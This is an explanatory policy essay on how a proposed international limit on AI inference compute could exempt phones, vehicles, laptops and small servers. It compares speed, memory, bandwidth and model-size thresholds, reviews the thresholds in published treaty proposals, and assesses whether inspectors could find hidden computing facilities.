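# Exempting phones, vehicles, personal computers and small servers from limits on AI inference

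## What an inference limit is and why small devices would be exempted

An inference limit is a rule that caps, licenses or monitors the computing power people use to run AI models. No country has one in force. Several groups have proposed international agreements that would either include such a limit or supervise the hardware that runs AI models. The drafters of any such agreement have to decide which machines are too small to count. Phones, cars, laptops and small office servers can all run AI models. Exempting them would leave a great deal of computing power outside the limit, but a limit that covered them would be close to unenforceable.

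### Training, inference and how to count them

Developers train a modern AI model by feeding a neural network large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, such as when a chatbot answers a question or a car's computer picks out a cyclist in a camera image. It can happen on any hardware that can hold a copy of the parameters and run the model fast enough to be useful.

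Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, so both can be measured in FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, uses FLOP for the amount of computing and FLOP/s (operations per second) for the speed of the hardware. A regulator can limit the total FLOP used in a training run because the run ends. Inference continues for as long as anyone wants outputs, so a limit on FLOP/s fits it better.

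The usual yardstick for speed is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, uses it in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It). The draft defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives 15,840, the chip's "total processing performance", which is the measure US export controls use.

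The time a computation takes is its number of operations divided by the speed of the hardware. European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training reaches 10^25 operations. One H100 at full speed would need about 320 years to perform that many, and a thousand H100s would need about four months. In practice, chips run well below full speed, so the true times are longer.

### Why anyone would limit inference

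The compute thresholds that governments have adopted so far apply to training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three regimes: the EU AI Act, which is in force; a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report very large training runs; and Britain's emerging code of practice, which has no statutory force. None of them imposes an obligation on inference. Developers of models above the EU's training threshold do have duties that continue after release, such as reporting serious incidents, but the amount of inference does not affect whether those duties apply. Anyone drafting an inference limit would therefore have to work from proposals rather than an existing statute.

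According to Ansari, counting only training made sense while a few laboratories ran a few very long computations that determined what the best models could do. Since then, developers have found that a model often does better if it reasons for longer before answering, or answers many times and keeps the best attempt. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation at inference. A developer can use this trade-off to stay under a training threshold.

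Once a model is trained, the available hardware determines how many copies can run at once and how fast. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, worries about AI systems that run hundreds of times faster than people and combine into groups more effective than any human organisation. A training threshold does not address this, because the computation used in training is the same whether the owner runs one copy or a million.

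Inference also contributes to training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that developers now train models on text generated by other models, and that self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself, relies heavily on inference-style computation. Hardware that a treaty exempts because it only does inference could therefore produce much of the training data for a new model.

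The longer governments wait to start an agreement, the stronger the case for an inference limit becomes, and the more the exemption matters. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the fuller statement of MIRI's plan, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that governments would have to control inference as well as training once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or one that could automate much of AI development. They argue for stopping before that point, partly because controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

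### Three proposals

The proposal closest to a pure inference limit comes from Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He would cap both the total computation that goes into a model's output and the rate at which an AI system computes while it runs. The rate cap is meant to stop AI from operating too quickly for people to control. The *Appendixes* to his essay, Keep the Future Human, define the rate as the computation that goes into the next output divided by the time since the last one. For a single network running steadily, that is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. He would set the rate cap at the scale of the very largest data centres, with a much lower threshold for reporting and extra verification.

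*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is more centralised. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* says the plan would funnel all frontier development through one international body and use categorical prohibitions instead of graduated restrictions. For national regulators, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out three tiers of licence. One covers training large models, and another covers applications built on licensed models. The third, a compute licence, applies to cloud providers and data centres above a certain computing speed, which would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. The compute licence depends on the facility's speed, regardless of whether its machines are training models or running them.

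MIRI's draft treaty bans large training runs and requires owners to register any sizeable cluster of AI chips and place it in a declared facility, where inspectors check that nobody is using it for prohibited training. Running existing models there stays legal, with no cap on inference. The draft is relevant to inference limits because it also needs a threshold of hardware below which nobody has to register anything. It sets that threshold at a cluster worth about half a million dollars.

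### The case for leaving small devices out

Inspectors can find large computing facilities more easily than small ones. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips is easy to locate and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult. A phone or a car computer is far smaller than even a 100-chip facility, and there are billions of phones. Extending the limit to smaller devices would take more enforcement effort for less benefit, because inspectors would have more machines to look for and each one they found would have less computing power.

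Inspecting a laptop would also be more intrusive than inspecting a data centre, because it would expose somebody's letters and medical questions rather than a company's business. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring training runs. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively, and regard it as "certainly not morally desirable" in any case. Their reluctance carries some weight because they would ban whole fields of AI research.

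Many small devices also do work that there is no reason to limit, and driver assistance is the clearest example. A car's computer runs neural networks on camera images many times a second, and it must keep doing so in a tunnel with no signal. Aguirre's scheme would require large clusters to get regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. That requirement would be workable for a data centre but not for a car at motorway speed, and Aguirre does not propose it for cars. Aguirre would leave self-driving cars under the safety rules that already govern them. MIRI's draft also allows special treatment for self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but only for training runs. Its limits do not cover the computers inside the cars because those computers are small.

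Finally, an agreement has to survive public debate. When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Plan A*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, critics called its chip controls Orwellian. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. His defence, which would fail without an exemption for small devices, is largely that the rules would reach few people. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register, but nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop.

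### What an exemption gives away

An exemption applies to each device separately, but the danger comes from the total computing power that somebody can assemble from exempt devices. Nobody would bother to license a device with a hundredth of the speed of an H100, but a million of them have, on paper, as much computing power as 10,000 H100s. In one building, that would be a data centre of roughly the smallest size that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find. Spread over a million homes, the same computing power would be legal and invisible.

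Astral Codex Ten makes the standard argument that slow connections and small memories make many small chips far less useful than their combined speed suggests. The largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used data-centre chips in different places. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on small devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which not even the Chinese government could use in secret.

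That is a good answer for training but a weaker one for inference. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange results constantly over very fast links, but a thousand unrelated questions can go to a thousand devices that never communicate. Generating training data and running many independent copies of a model can be split up in the same way. Each device mainly needs to be able to hold the model, which for a phone means a small one, so the value of the exempt devices depends heavily on how good small models are.

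Over time, a fixed limit would start to cover machines that its drafters meant to exempt, while the machines still below it became capable of more than the drafters had allowed for. Keep the Future Human concedes that as chips get faster, a fixed limit would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single graphics processors. Small models have also been improving. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the training computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, or by a factor of about 240 over five years. They warn that if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous.

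The proposals address parts of this problem. MIRI's draft exempts consumer devices but would restrict research into distributed training and into training methods suited to consumer hardware, to keep people from learning how to use the devices together. Plan A would leave consumer devices alone until production seemed on course to double. Governments might then need to ration production through tradable permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI. These remedies are aimed at training. A chip that cannot train a model might still be able to run one, so an inference limit would need additional measures.

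These authors all want an exemption, but they disagree about how large it should be and what should happen when it stops being safe.

### Ways to draw the line, and two tests

The most direct method is to exempt any device below a certain throughput, the number of operations it can perform per second. A regulator can read throughput from a specification sheet or measure it in a laboratory, but it doesn't indicate what the device is for. For example, a graphics card for video games may be faster than a small office server.

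A drafter could instead exempt anyone running a model below a certain size. This is closer to what people worry about, since larger models have generally been more capable. But it would exempt a data centre running a million copies of a small model, and an outsider cannot easily tell which model a machine is running.

The remaining option is to exempt devices by deployment class, so that phones, vehicles, personal computers and small servers are exempt whatever their exact speed. The public would easily understand this rule. But manufacturers choose what to call their products, and a room full of personal computers can do the work of a data centre. A treaty could also combine methods, for instance by exempting phones only up to a certain speed.

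Two tests apply to any of these rules. The first is whether governments can enforce it, which depends on whether a manufacturer, customs officer or inspector can tell that a device is exempt without looking into what its owner does with it. The second is whether somebody can get around it by combining exempt devices to do the work of a facility that the limit covers.

The tests conflict because a lower threshold shrinks the exempt pool but increases the number of machines that somebody has to check. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents partly because lower ones looked increasingly infeasible to police, though they allow that it may have to come down to eight.

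## Choosing what to measure: speed, memory or model size

A threshold works only if it measures something that limits what a device can do. Three properties of the hardware limit inference: how much memory it has, how fast the chip reads that memory, and how fast it does arithmetic. Phones, desktops and data-centre chips combine these in very different proportions. One desktop computer on sale in 2026 has an eighth of an H100's arithmetic speed but more than one and a half times its memory, so it would count as small if the threshold measured arithmetic speed and large if it measured memory.

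### How a device runs a model

To run a model, a device has to hold its parameters, also called weights, in memory. The memory they need is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each, so a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each needs 16 GB. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, called quantisation, cuts that to 4 GB, usually with a small loss of quality. Real 4-bit formats use slightly more than 4 bits per parameter. *HyPAIC* (Ha, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Nvidia's format that work out to about 4.5 bits, so 128 GB of memory holds at most 227 billion parameters. The device also needs memory for the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that grows with the length of the conversation.

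The device then reads the prompt. It can process all the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words) together, using each weight many times per fetch from memory, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion for the 8-billion-parameter model, so a 2,000-token prompt takes about 32 trillion. The developer tzakharko, in *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5*, measured the graphics processor in a current iPhone chip at 7.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that speed the prompt takes a little over four seconds. An H100 at full speed would need about 0.03 seconds.

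Writing the answer is a different kind of work. The model produces one token at a time, each depending on the one before, and for every token the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RooflineBench*, a method for measuring models on small devices, compare two times for each token:

Arithmetic time = 2 × parameters ÷ operations per second

Memory time = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth

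The longer of the compute time and the memory time determines how fast a device generates tokens, and for a single user it is nearly always the memory time. The most tokens a device can generate per second is therefore its memory bandwidth divided by the bytes of weights it reads for each token. With 80 GB/s of bandwidth and 4 GB of weights read per token, the maximum is 20 tokens per second. Long conversations are slower because the device must also read the key-value cache, which grows with every token. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, a 2026 paper on small devices, adds a term for reading this cache.

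| Device | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, one user | Speed (TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone | about 77 GB/s | 19 tokens/s | about 120 |
| Gaming laptop chip (RTX 3070 Laptop) | 256 GB/s | 64 tokens/s | at least 650 |
| Desktop with unified memory (Nvidia DGX Spark) | 273 GB/s | 68 tokens/s | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | up to 4,100 GB/s | about 1,000 tokens/s | 15,840 |

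The phone's bandwidth is calculated from the memory clock on Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 Gen 5 Mobile Platform* page, assuming the usual 64-bit connection, and its speed is the one measured on the iPhone. The gaming figures come from *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) and describe a chip several years old. Current desktop cards are much faster. The DGX Spark is a $4,699 machine whose processor and graphics chip share 128 GB of memory. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists five stacks of memory for the H100 at up to 819 GB/s each, a maximum the chip does not quite reach.

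Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. It needs enough memory to hold all of them, about 560 GB at 4-bit precision, but the hardware reads only about 18 GB per token.

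The same mixture-of-experts design helps phones. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, so it needs about 20 GB of memory but only has to read under 2 GB of it per token. According to Android Headlines' *Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5*, the faster version of Qualcomm's phone chip supports up to 24 GB of memory, at a clock rate that implies a bandwidth of about 85 GB/s. A phone with that much memory and bandwidth could in principle write about 50 tokens a second, which Ha and colleagues treat as the mark of a smooth conversation. Qualcomm said in September that its next phone chips would run mixture-of-experts models of up to 30 billion parameters, as reported in Android Authority's *Qualcomm's next Snapdragon flagship chip wants your AI agents to stay on-device* (2026).

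A chip serving one user leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused. An H100 writing 1,000 tokens a second with the 8-billion-parameter model would use less than 2% of its 16-bit speed. Data centres use more of that capacity by serving many users together, since the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for every user's next token. On the figures above, an H100 would be limited by arithmetic rather than bandwidth from about 60 simultaneous users. *SPAD* (2025), a study of specialised inference chips, found the same shift at large batch sizes. Sharing the chip doesn't remove the bandwidth limit entirely, because each user has a separate key-value cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that reading those caches stays limited by bandwidth however many users share the chip.

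A phone's owner can also generate several outputs at once, for example to get 20 independent attempts at a problem or thousands of samples of training text. At its measured arithmetic speed, the iPhone could generate about 470 tokens a second in total, compared with 19 for a single conversation, if it had enough memory for all the caches and did not overheat.

### Speed

The full formula for total processing performance comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the US agency that administers those controls:

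TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can do in a second. The formula doubles this number because a multiplication and an addition conventionally count as two operations. The bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied. Officials add the results for all the processors on a chip, and if the chip handles several bit lengths, they use the one that gives the highest score.

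Chips typically do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same score for either length. In the agency's example, a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800 in both cases. Without this correction, makers could move a chip across a threshold by quoting its speed for a different number format.

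TPP's weighting by bit length understates the inference capacity of chips that specialise in short numbers. A model quantised to 4 bits needs about as many operations per token as the 16-bit original. The DGX Spark does 500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it an eighth of the H100's TPP. But the H100 does 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and twice that at 8, so without the weighting the Spark has a quarter of the H100's best rate, or half its 16-bit rate. A TPP threshold would therefore exempt more of these machines than a drafter who set it in H100-equivalents might expect.

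A data sheet can also overstate a chip's speed. Some makers quote "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip part of the arithmetic in a specially prepared model. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) warns buyers about this, though the company stands to benefit from the comparison because it usually quotes the lower, dense speed. TPP is based on dense speeds, so a customs officer would need to know which kind the data sheet gives, and at what bit length.

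TPP is a theoretical peak, and the earlier figures show how little of it a single conversation can use. This is only a limited problem for a treaty, because peak speed doesn't depend on the owner's software and sets an upper limit on how many tokens a device can generate, even when it processes many requests at once. Adding up the TPP of all exempt devices will overstate their capacity for ordinary conversations. The total will be closer to their capacity for bulk generation, which should worry drafters more.

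A speed threshold has a serious weakness because two machines of equal speed may hold models of very different sizes. Nvidia's H200 has almost exactly the same TPP as the H100 (15,832) but 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

### Memory

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, shows how much memory can vary among clusters that stay below the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's proposed agreement. His subject is training, and he argues that a determined developer could train very large models on scattered clusters that each stay below the threshold. The fastest chip is often not the best one for this. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100s are slightly slower in total, at 15.76 H100-equivalents, but have 4,000 GB. Twenty-six of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips match the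 speed of the A100s and have 3,328 GB, while seventeen of Google's TPU v6e chips have only 544 GB. A regulator who measures only speed would treat these clusters as roughly equal, although the A100 cluster has about seven times the memory of the TPU cluster.

Rahman proposes adding a second threshold at 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster would need registration if it exceeded either threshold. He estimates that this would cut the largest model that fits on one unregistered cluster from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, force an evader to run about five times as many clusters for a model of equal quality, and raise the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations by roughly half. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which announced the change, estimates that the cost would nearly double. Rahman acknowledges that evasion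 would still be possible, though more expensive.

The reasoning carries over to inference, but 1,280 GB is far too high. A 91-billion-parameter model that fills 1,280 GB during training uses about 14 bytes per parameter, because training has to store much more than the weights. Inference at 4 bits needs little more than half a byte per parameter, so a cluster at Rahman's threshold could hold a model of about 2.3 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 900 GB and would fit with room for its users' caches. An inference limit set at 1,280 GB would exempt clusters able to run some of the largest models available for download.

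It is also unclear which memory counts. Data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. Gaming cards use a different type, GDDR, and phones and unified-memory desktops use a low-power type, LPDDR. MIRI's revised clause covers "accelerator memory", which could include all three, but the accompanying explanation mentions only high-bandwidth memory. Rahman specifies HBM and expects rendering farms, which use gaming-type cards to produce film and animation, to stay outside. (One of his sentences puts the threshold at 4,000 GB, apparently by mistake, since the same sentence describes it as usually 17 or more specialised chips.)

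A treaty would need to specify whether its memory threshold counts LPDDR or only HBM, because the difference is large for the DGX Spark. Ha and colleagues at the memory maker SK hynix simulated various numbers of these desktops running Kimi K2.5 and found that eight were enough for an acceptable speed. Eight Sparks cost about $37,600 and have 1,024 GB of memory, but their combined TPP is that of a single H100. If LPDDR counts, an eleventh Spark takes the group over the 1,280 GB threshold. If only HBM counts, the speed threshold alone applies, and the owner can connect 126 Sparks before having to register.

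Counting every kind of memory would cause the opposite problem, because the limits would then cover many ordinary database servers. Ma and Patterson list a typical module of server memory at 64 GB, so a server with 21 modules would exceed the threshold. Such servers would run large models slowly, because each module reads at only 51 GB/s. A better clause would cover any type of memory that an AI processor can read directly above a stated rate. That would include GDDR and unified memory but exclude most database servers.

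A definition based on how fast memory can be read would also last longer than one that lists types of memory. Memory makers, including SK hynix, are developing high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory found in storage drives so that a processor can read it quickly. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, one stack holds 512 GB and reads as fast as a stack of the newest HBM, which holds 48 GB. Frequent writing wears the flash out, but a model's weights do not change during inference. Ha and colleagues propose a desktop with this flash connected directly to its graphics chip. In simulation, one such desktop roughly matched eight Sparks on a trillion-parameter model. Nobody has built it, and its power and cooling problems are unsolved, but a clause that mentions only HBM, or only today's types of working memory, would not cover it.

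A device can run a model too large for its memory by keeping part of the model on its storage drive and fetching the weights as it needs them. Ha and colleagues found that this slows the Spark to single-digit tokens per second, which they call impractical. That would be too slow for a conversation, but at five tokens a second, a machine left running overnight could still generate well over 100,000 tokens.

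### Bandwidth and the January 2026 US rule

Since memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can run inference for a single user, a drafter might measure that instead of speed. The United States now uses both measures in its export controls. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its treatment of some chips bound for China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Officials then review the licence application case by case instead of starting from a presumption of refusal, but the chip is not exempt from licensing.

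The thresholds fit two products that the rule names. One is the H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The other is AMD's MI325X, which is just under both thresholds, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The thresholds have no bearing on phones, which are lower by a factor of more than 70 in bandwidth and 170 in speed. A treaty could still borrow the rule's wording and its requirement that a chip be below both thresholds.

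The wording avoids the ambiguity in MIRI's clause. "Total DRAM bandwidth" covers all the traffic between the processor and its DRAM, the standard type of working memory, wherever the memory chips sit. The text gives HBM and GDDR as examples, and the definition is broad enough to include the LPDDR in a phone or a Spark. It does not cover flash, and it would miss a chip that kept a whole model in the small, very fast memory on the processor itself. A small model might fit there, but Ma and Patterson note that large models outgrew such memory so quickly that Cerebras and Groq, which had tried to rely on it, both later had to add external DRAM.

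The rule also shows how a government could check hardware figures. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test chips from each shipment, either all of them or a sample, to confirm their speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. A similar test, done once for each new model of phone or laptop, could establish whether the whole product line is exempt.

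The parts of the rule that depend on how people use the chips look much weaker. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. A buyer in China can pass chips on to somebody else, and a prohibited customer can use them remotely through a cloud service. The paper does credit the laboratory test as an independent check on what the chips can do. This is an argument for basing an exemption on measurements of the device rather than on how it is used.

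Bandwidth alone would be a poor measure, however. The DGX Spark has nearly the same bandwidth as the old gaming chip but can hold a model of 200 billion parameters, far larger than the gaming chip can. Measuring by bandwidth instead of speed would also make the same pool of exempt phones look more than twice as large, because a phone has about one-130th of an H100's TPP but more than one-sixtieth of its bandwidth. And for bulk generation, where a device writes many answers at once, bandwidth matters less and speed matters more.

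### Model size

A drafter who exempted small models instead of small devices would have to define "small". Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters in total but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. If the rule counted active parameters, Kimi would count as smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, an older model that uses all its parameters for every token. Yet in scores that Ha and colleagues collected on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Kimi got 87.1%, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama got 66.4% and the 405-billion-parameter version got 73.3%. Counting total parameters would avoid this problem, but Kimi would then count as more than twice the size of the 405-billion-parameter Llama, even though it needs far less computation per token.

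Measuring model size in gigabytes would be worse than counting parameters, because an owner could quantise a model from 16 bits per parameter to 4 and fit four times as many parameters under the same limit.

Neither count reliably indicates ability. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which makes the small model better than its size and training would suggest. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that reusing an existing model this way can reduce the training computation by a factor of up to about ten. Their estimate concerns training thresholds, but distillation has a similar consequence for a size exemption, because some of the small model's ability comes from the computation used to train the large one.

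A small model can also narrow the gap with larger ones by thinking for longer, which is the trade-off Ansari described. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation for inference can typically replace a hundredfold increase in training computation. For mathematics and coding, they think 100,000 to a million times more inference computation can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training computation. They warn that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. On a phone writing 20 tokens a second, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 50 seconds. A hundred times as much thinking would take nearly an hour and a half, and a thousand times as much would take about 14 hours. One phone is poorly suited to this, but if the extra computation consists of separate attempts, they can be divided among many phones.

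A rule based on model size would be hard to check. A manufacturer knows how much memory it put in a laptop but not which models the buyer has downloaded since, and customs officers see the laptop before anyone has installed a model. An inspector would have to search the machine for the file of weights. The file's size would give a rough parameter count, but only for models the owner had left on the machine that day. Comparing the file with a list of known models would not help much, because quantising a model or training it a little further changes its weights.

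Operating system makers could in principle report which models people run, but this would require monitoring software on every private computer, and owners who wanted to hide something could install a different system. Scher and colleagues thought similar monitoring of consumer machines was neither effective nor desirable. A size limit is easier to apply to those who publish or sell models, because there are fewer of them and parameter counts are usually public. But that limit would regulate the release of models and would not help an inspector determine whether a particular machine is exempt.

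A memory threshold roughly limits the size of the model a device can run, without anyone having to check which models are on it. A phone with 24 GB of memory cannot hold more than about 43 billion parameters at 4 bits each, whatever its owner downloads. This is the main reason to prefer an exemption that requires a device to fall below both a memory threshold and a speed threshold, which limits total output.

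| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Can an official read it from a specification sheet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (TPP) | Fast chips of any type, including those that serve many users at once | Slower machines with large memories; it also undercounts chips built for 4-bit arithmetic | Yes, if the sheet gives the dense speed and the bit length |
| Memory capacity | Machines that can hold large models, even slow ones | Fast machines running many copies of a small model; gaming cards, unified memory and flash if the clause covers only HBM | Yes, but the treaty has to define which memory counts |
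| Memory bandwidth | Machines that write quickly for one user | Large but slow memories; models held in flash or on the processor itself | Usually, though a phone's sheet may give only a clock rate |
| Speed and memory capacity together | Fast machines and machines that can hold large models | Groups of small devices that each stay below both thresholds | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Model size | Large models on any hardware | Many copies of a small model; distilled models; small models that reason for longer | No, because it depends on what the owner runs |

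## Where to set the threshold

A drafter who has decided to measure speed and memory still has to choose a threshold for each. Nearly all the published proposals give their thresholds as speeds, and the highest is more than 10,000 times the lowest. These thresholds are meant for whole facilities rather than single devices, but the limit for exempting phones and laptops has to be lower than the threshold for facilities.

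### The proposed numbers

The lowest proposed threshold for a cluster is eight H100s, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which treats that much unmonitored hardware as clearly safe. MIRI's draft treaty sets the threshold at 16 H100s, on the view that this is probably still safe for some time. The treaty's threshold triggers registration and monitoring and does not cap cluster size.

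Scher and colleagues derived 16 mainly from their limits on training. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Sixteen H100s, running at half their 8-bit speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24. Somebody with unregistered chips could therefore do a run that needs approval, but a banned run would be impractically slow. They also note that very few individuals own $500,000 worth of chips. Their agreement has a second, lower threshold that is closer to a device exemption. Governments would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor chip sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so that nobody could build a large cluster out of loose chips.

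*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan to prevent superintelligence for two decades, would require a licence above 10^17 operations a second (about 100 H100s) and prohibit anything above 10^19 (about 10,000), as listed in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The plan also requires a licence for training at 10^25 operations and bans training above 10^27. A facility at either speed limit would need about three years at full speed to reach the corresponding training limit.

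Aguirre would require reporting above 10^18 operations a second (about 1,000 H100s) and set a cap at 10^20 (about 100,000 H100s). He argues for capping computation because inspectors can measure it, although it is an imperfect proxy for capability. He also suggests that models should be exempt from the strictest legal liability if their computation stays at least ten times below the caps, which for speed means at most 10^19 operations a second.

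| H100-equivalents | Proposed by | What happens above it | Approximate cost of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scher and colleagues | Governments try to monitor the sale | $31,000 |
| 8 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Monitoring | $250,000 |
| 16 | Scher and colleagues | Registration and monitoring | $500,000 |
| 100 | *A Narrow Path* | Licence | $3 million |
| 1,000 | Aguirre | Reporting and extra verification | $30 million |
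| 10,000 | *A Narrow Path* | Prohibition | $300 million |
| 100,000 | Aguirre | Prohibition | $3–5 billion |

All the costs except the last use Scher and colleagues' 2025 price for H100s. The last is for a complete cluster, whose cost *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, estimates. Such a cluster would need 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

A threshold in operations per second has to specify the bit length of the numbers being processed. Aguirre equates 10^18 operations per second with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, presumably because he counted the B200's much faster arithmetic on shorter numbers. At 16 bits, a B200 is only a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so reaching 10^18 would take about 450 B200s. Unless the threshold fixes the bit length, an owner could be allowed either 100 B200s or 450, depending on how the operations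 are counted.

### Is 16 too low?

One reader of MIRI's plan has objected that a limit of 16 H100s is a little too low and suggested about 64 instead. The largest training runs so far have used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take 16 H100s roughly 2,000 years at half their 16-bit speed. The reader argues that the limit could be looser because those runs have not caused a catastrophe. Even if algorithms became ten times more efficient, 64 H100s would still need about 50 years to produce a model like today's best.

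MIRI, however, wants to stop training runs far smaller than today's largest. Its ban starts at 10^24 operations, 1/500 of the figure in the objection, and that difference accounts for most of the disagreement. Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed and halves all these training times. The choice between a threshold of 16 H100s and one of 64 depends on whether a model as good as today's best would be safe for anyone to have, which the objector assumes and MIRI does not.

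Both sides are arguing about training, but 16 H100s look much less harmless when used for inference. They have more than enough memory for Kimi K2.5, the trillion-parameter open-weight model, and at their full 16-bit speed they could generate almost 250,000 tokens a second with it. That is enough to run about 5,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each, which is fast enough for a smooth conversation. Real systems would manage far fewer, since no chip runs at full speed and each copy needs memory for its cache. But even several hundred copies of a strong model could do a considerable amount of work, and MIRI's threshold would let anyone with half a million dollars run them without registering.

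### What inspectors can find

Lowering the threshold only helps if somebody can enforce it. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, tried to work out how small a facility can be before enforcement fails. They divided enforcement into supervising known chips, making sure new chips go to supervised facilities, and finding existing hidden chips. They judged how well the published methods would work on facilities of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents.

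They concluded that, as the threshold falls, the search for hidden chips would fail first. Supervising a known chip doesn't get harder, and governments could track new AI chips from the factory because so few companies make them. But a smaller hidden facility is harder to tell from an ordinary building.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large water chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small stands out in a satellite image. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in these images. In its test sample, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

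A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of US commercial buildings. Its steady 100-kilowatt electricity use would also not stand out among the millions of mid-size commercial buildings in the United States.

These estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could completely rule out a hidden facility, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Researchers have traced nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a very loose upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

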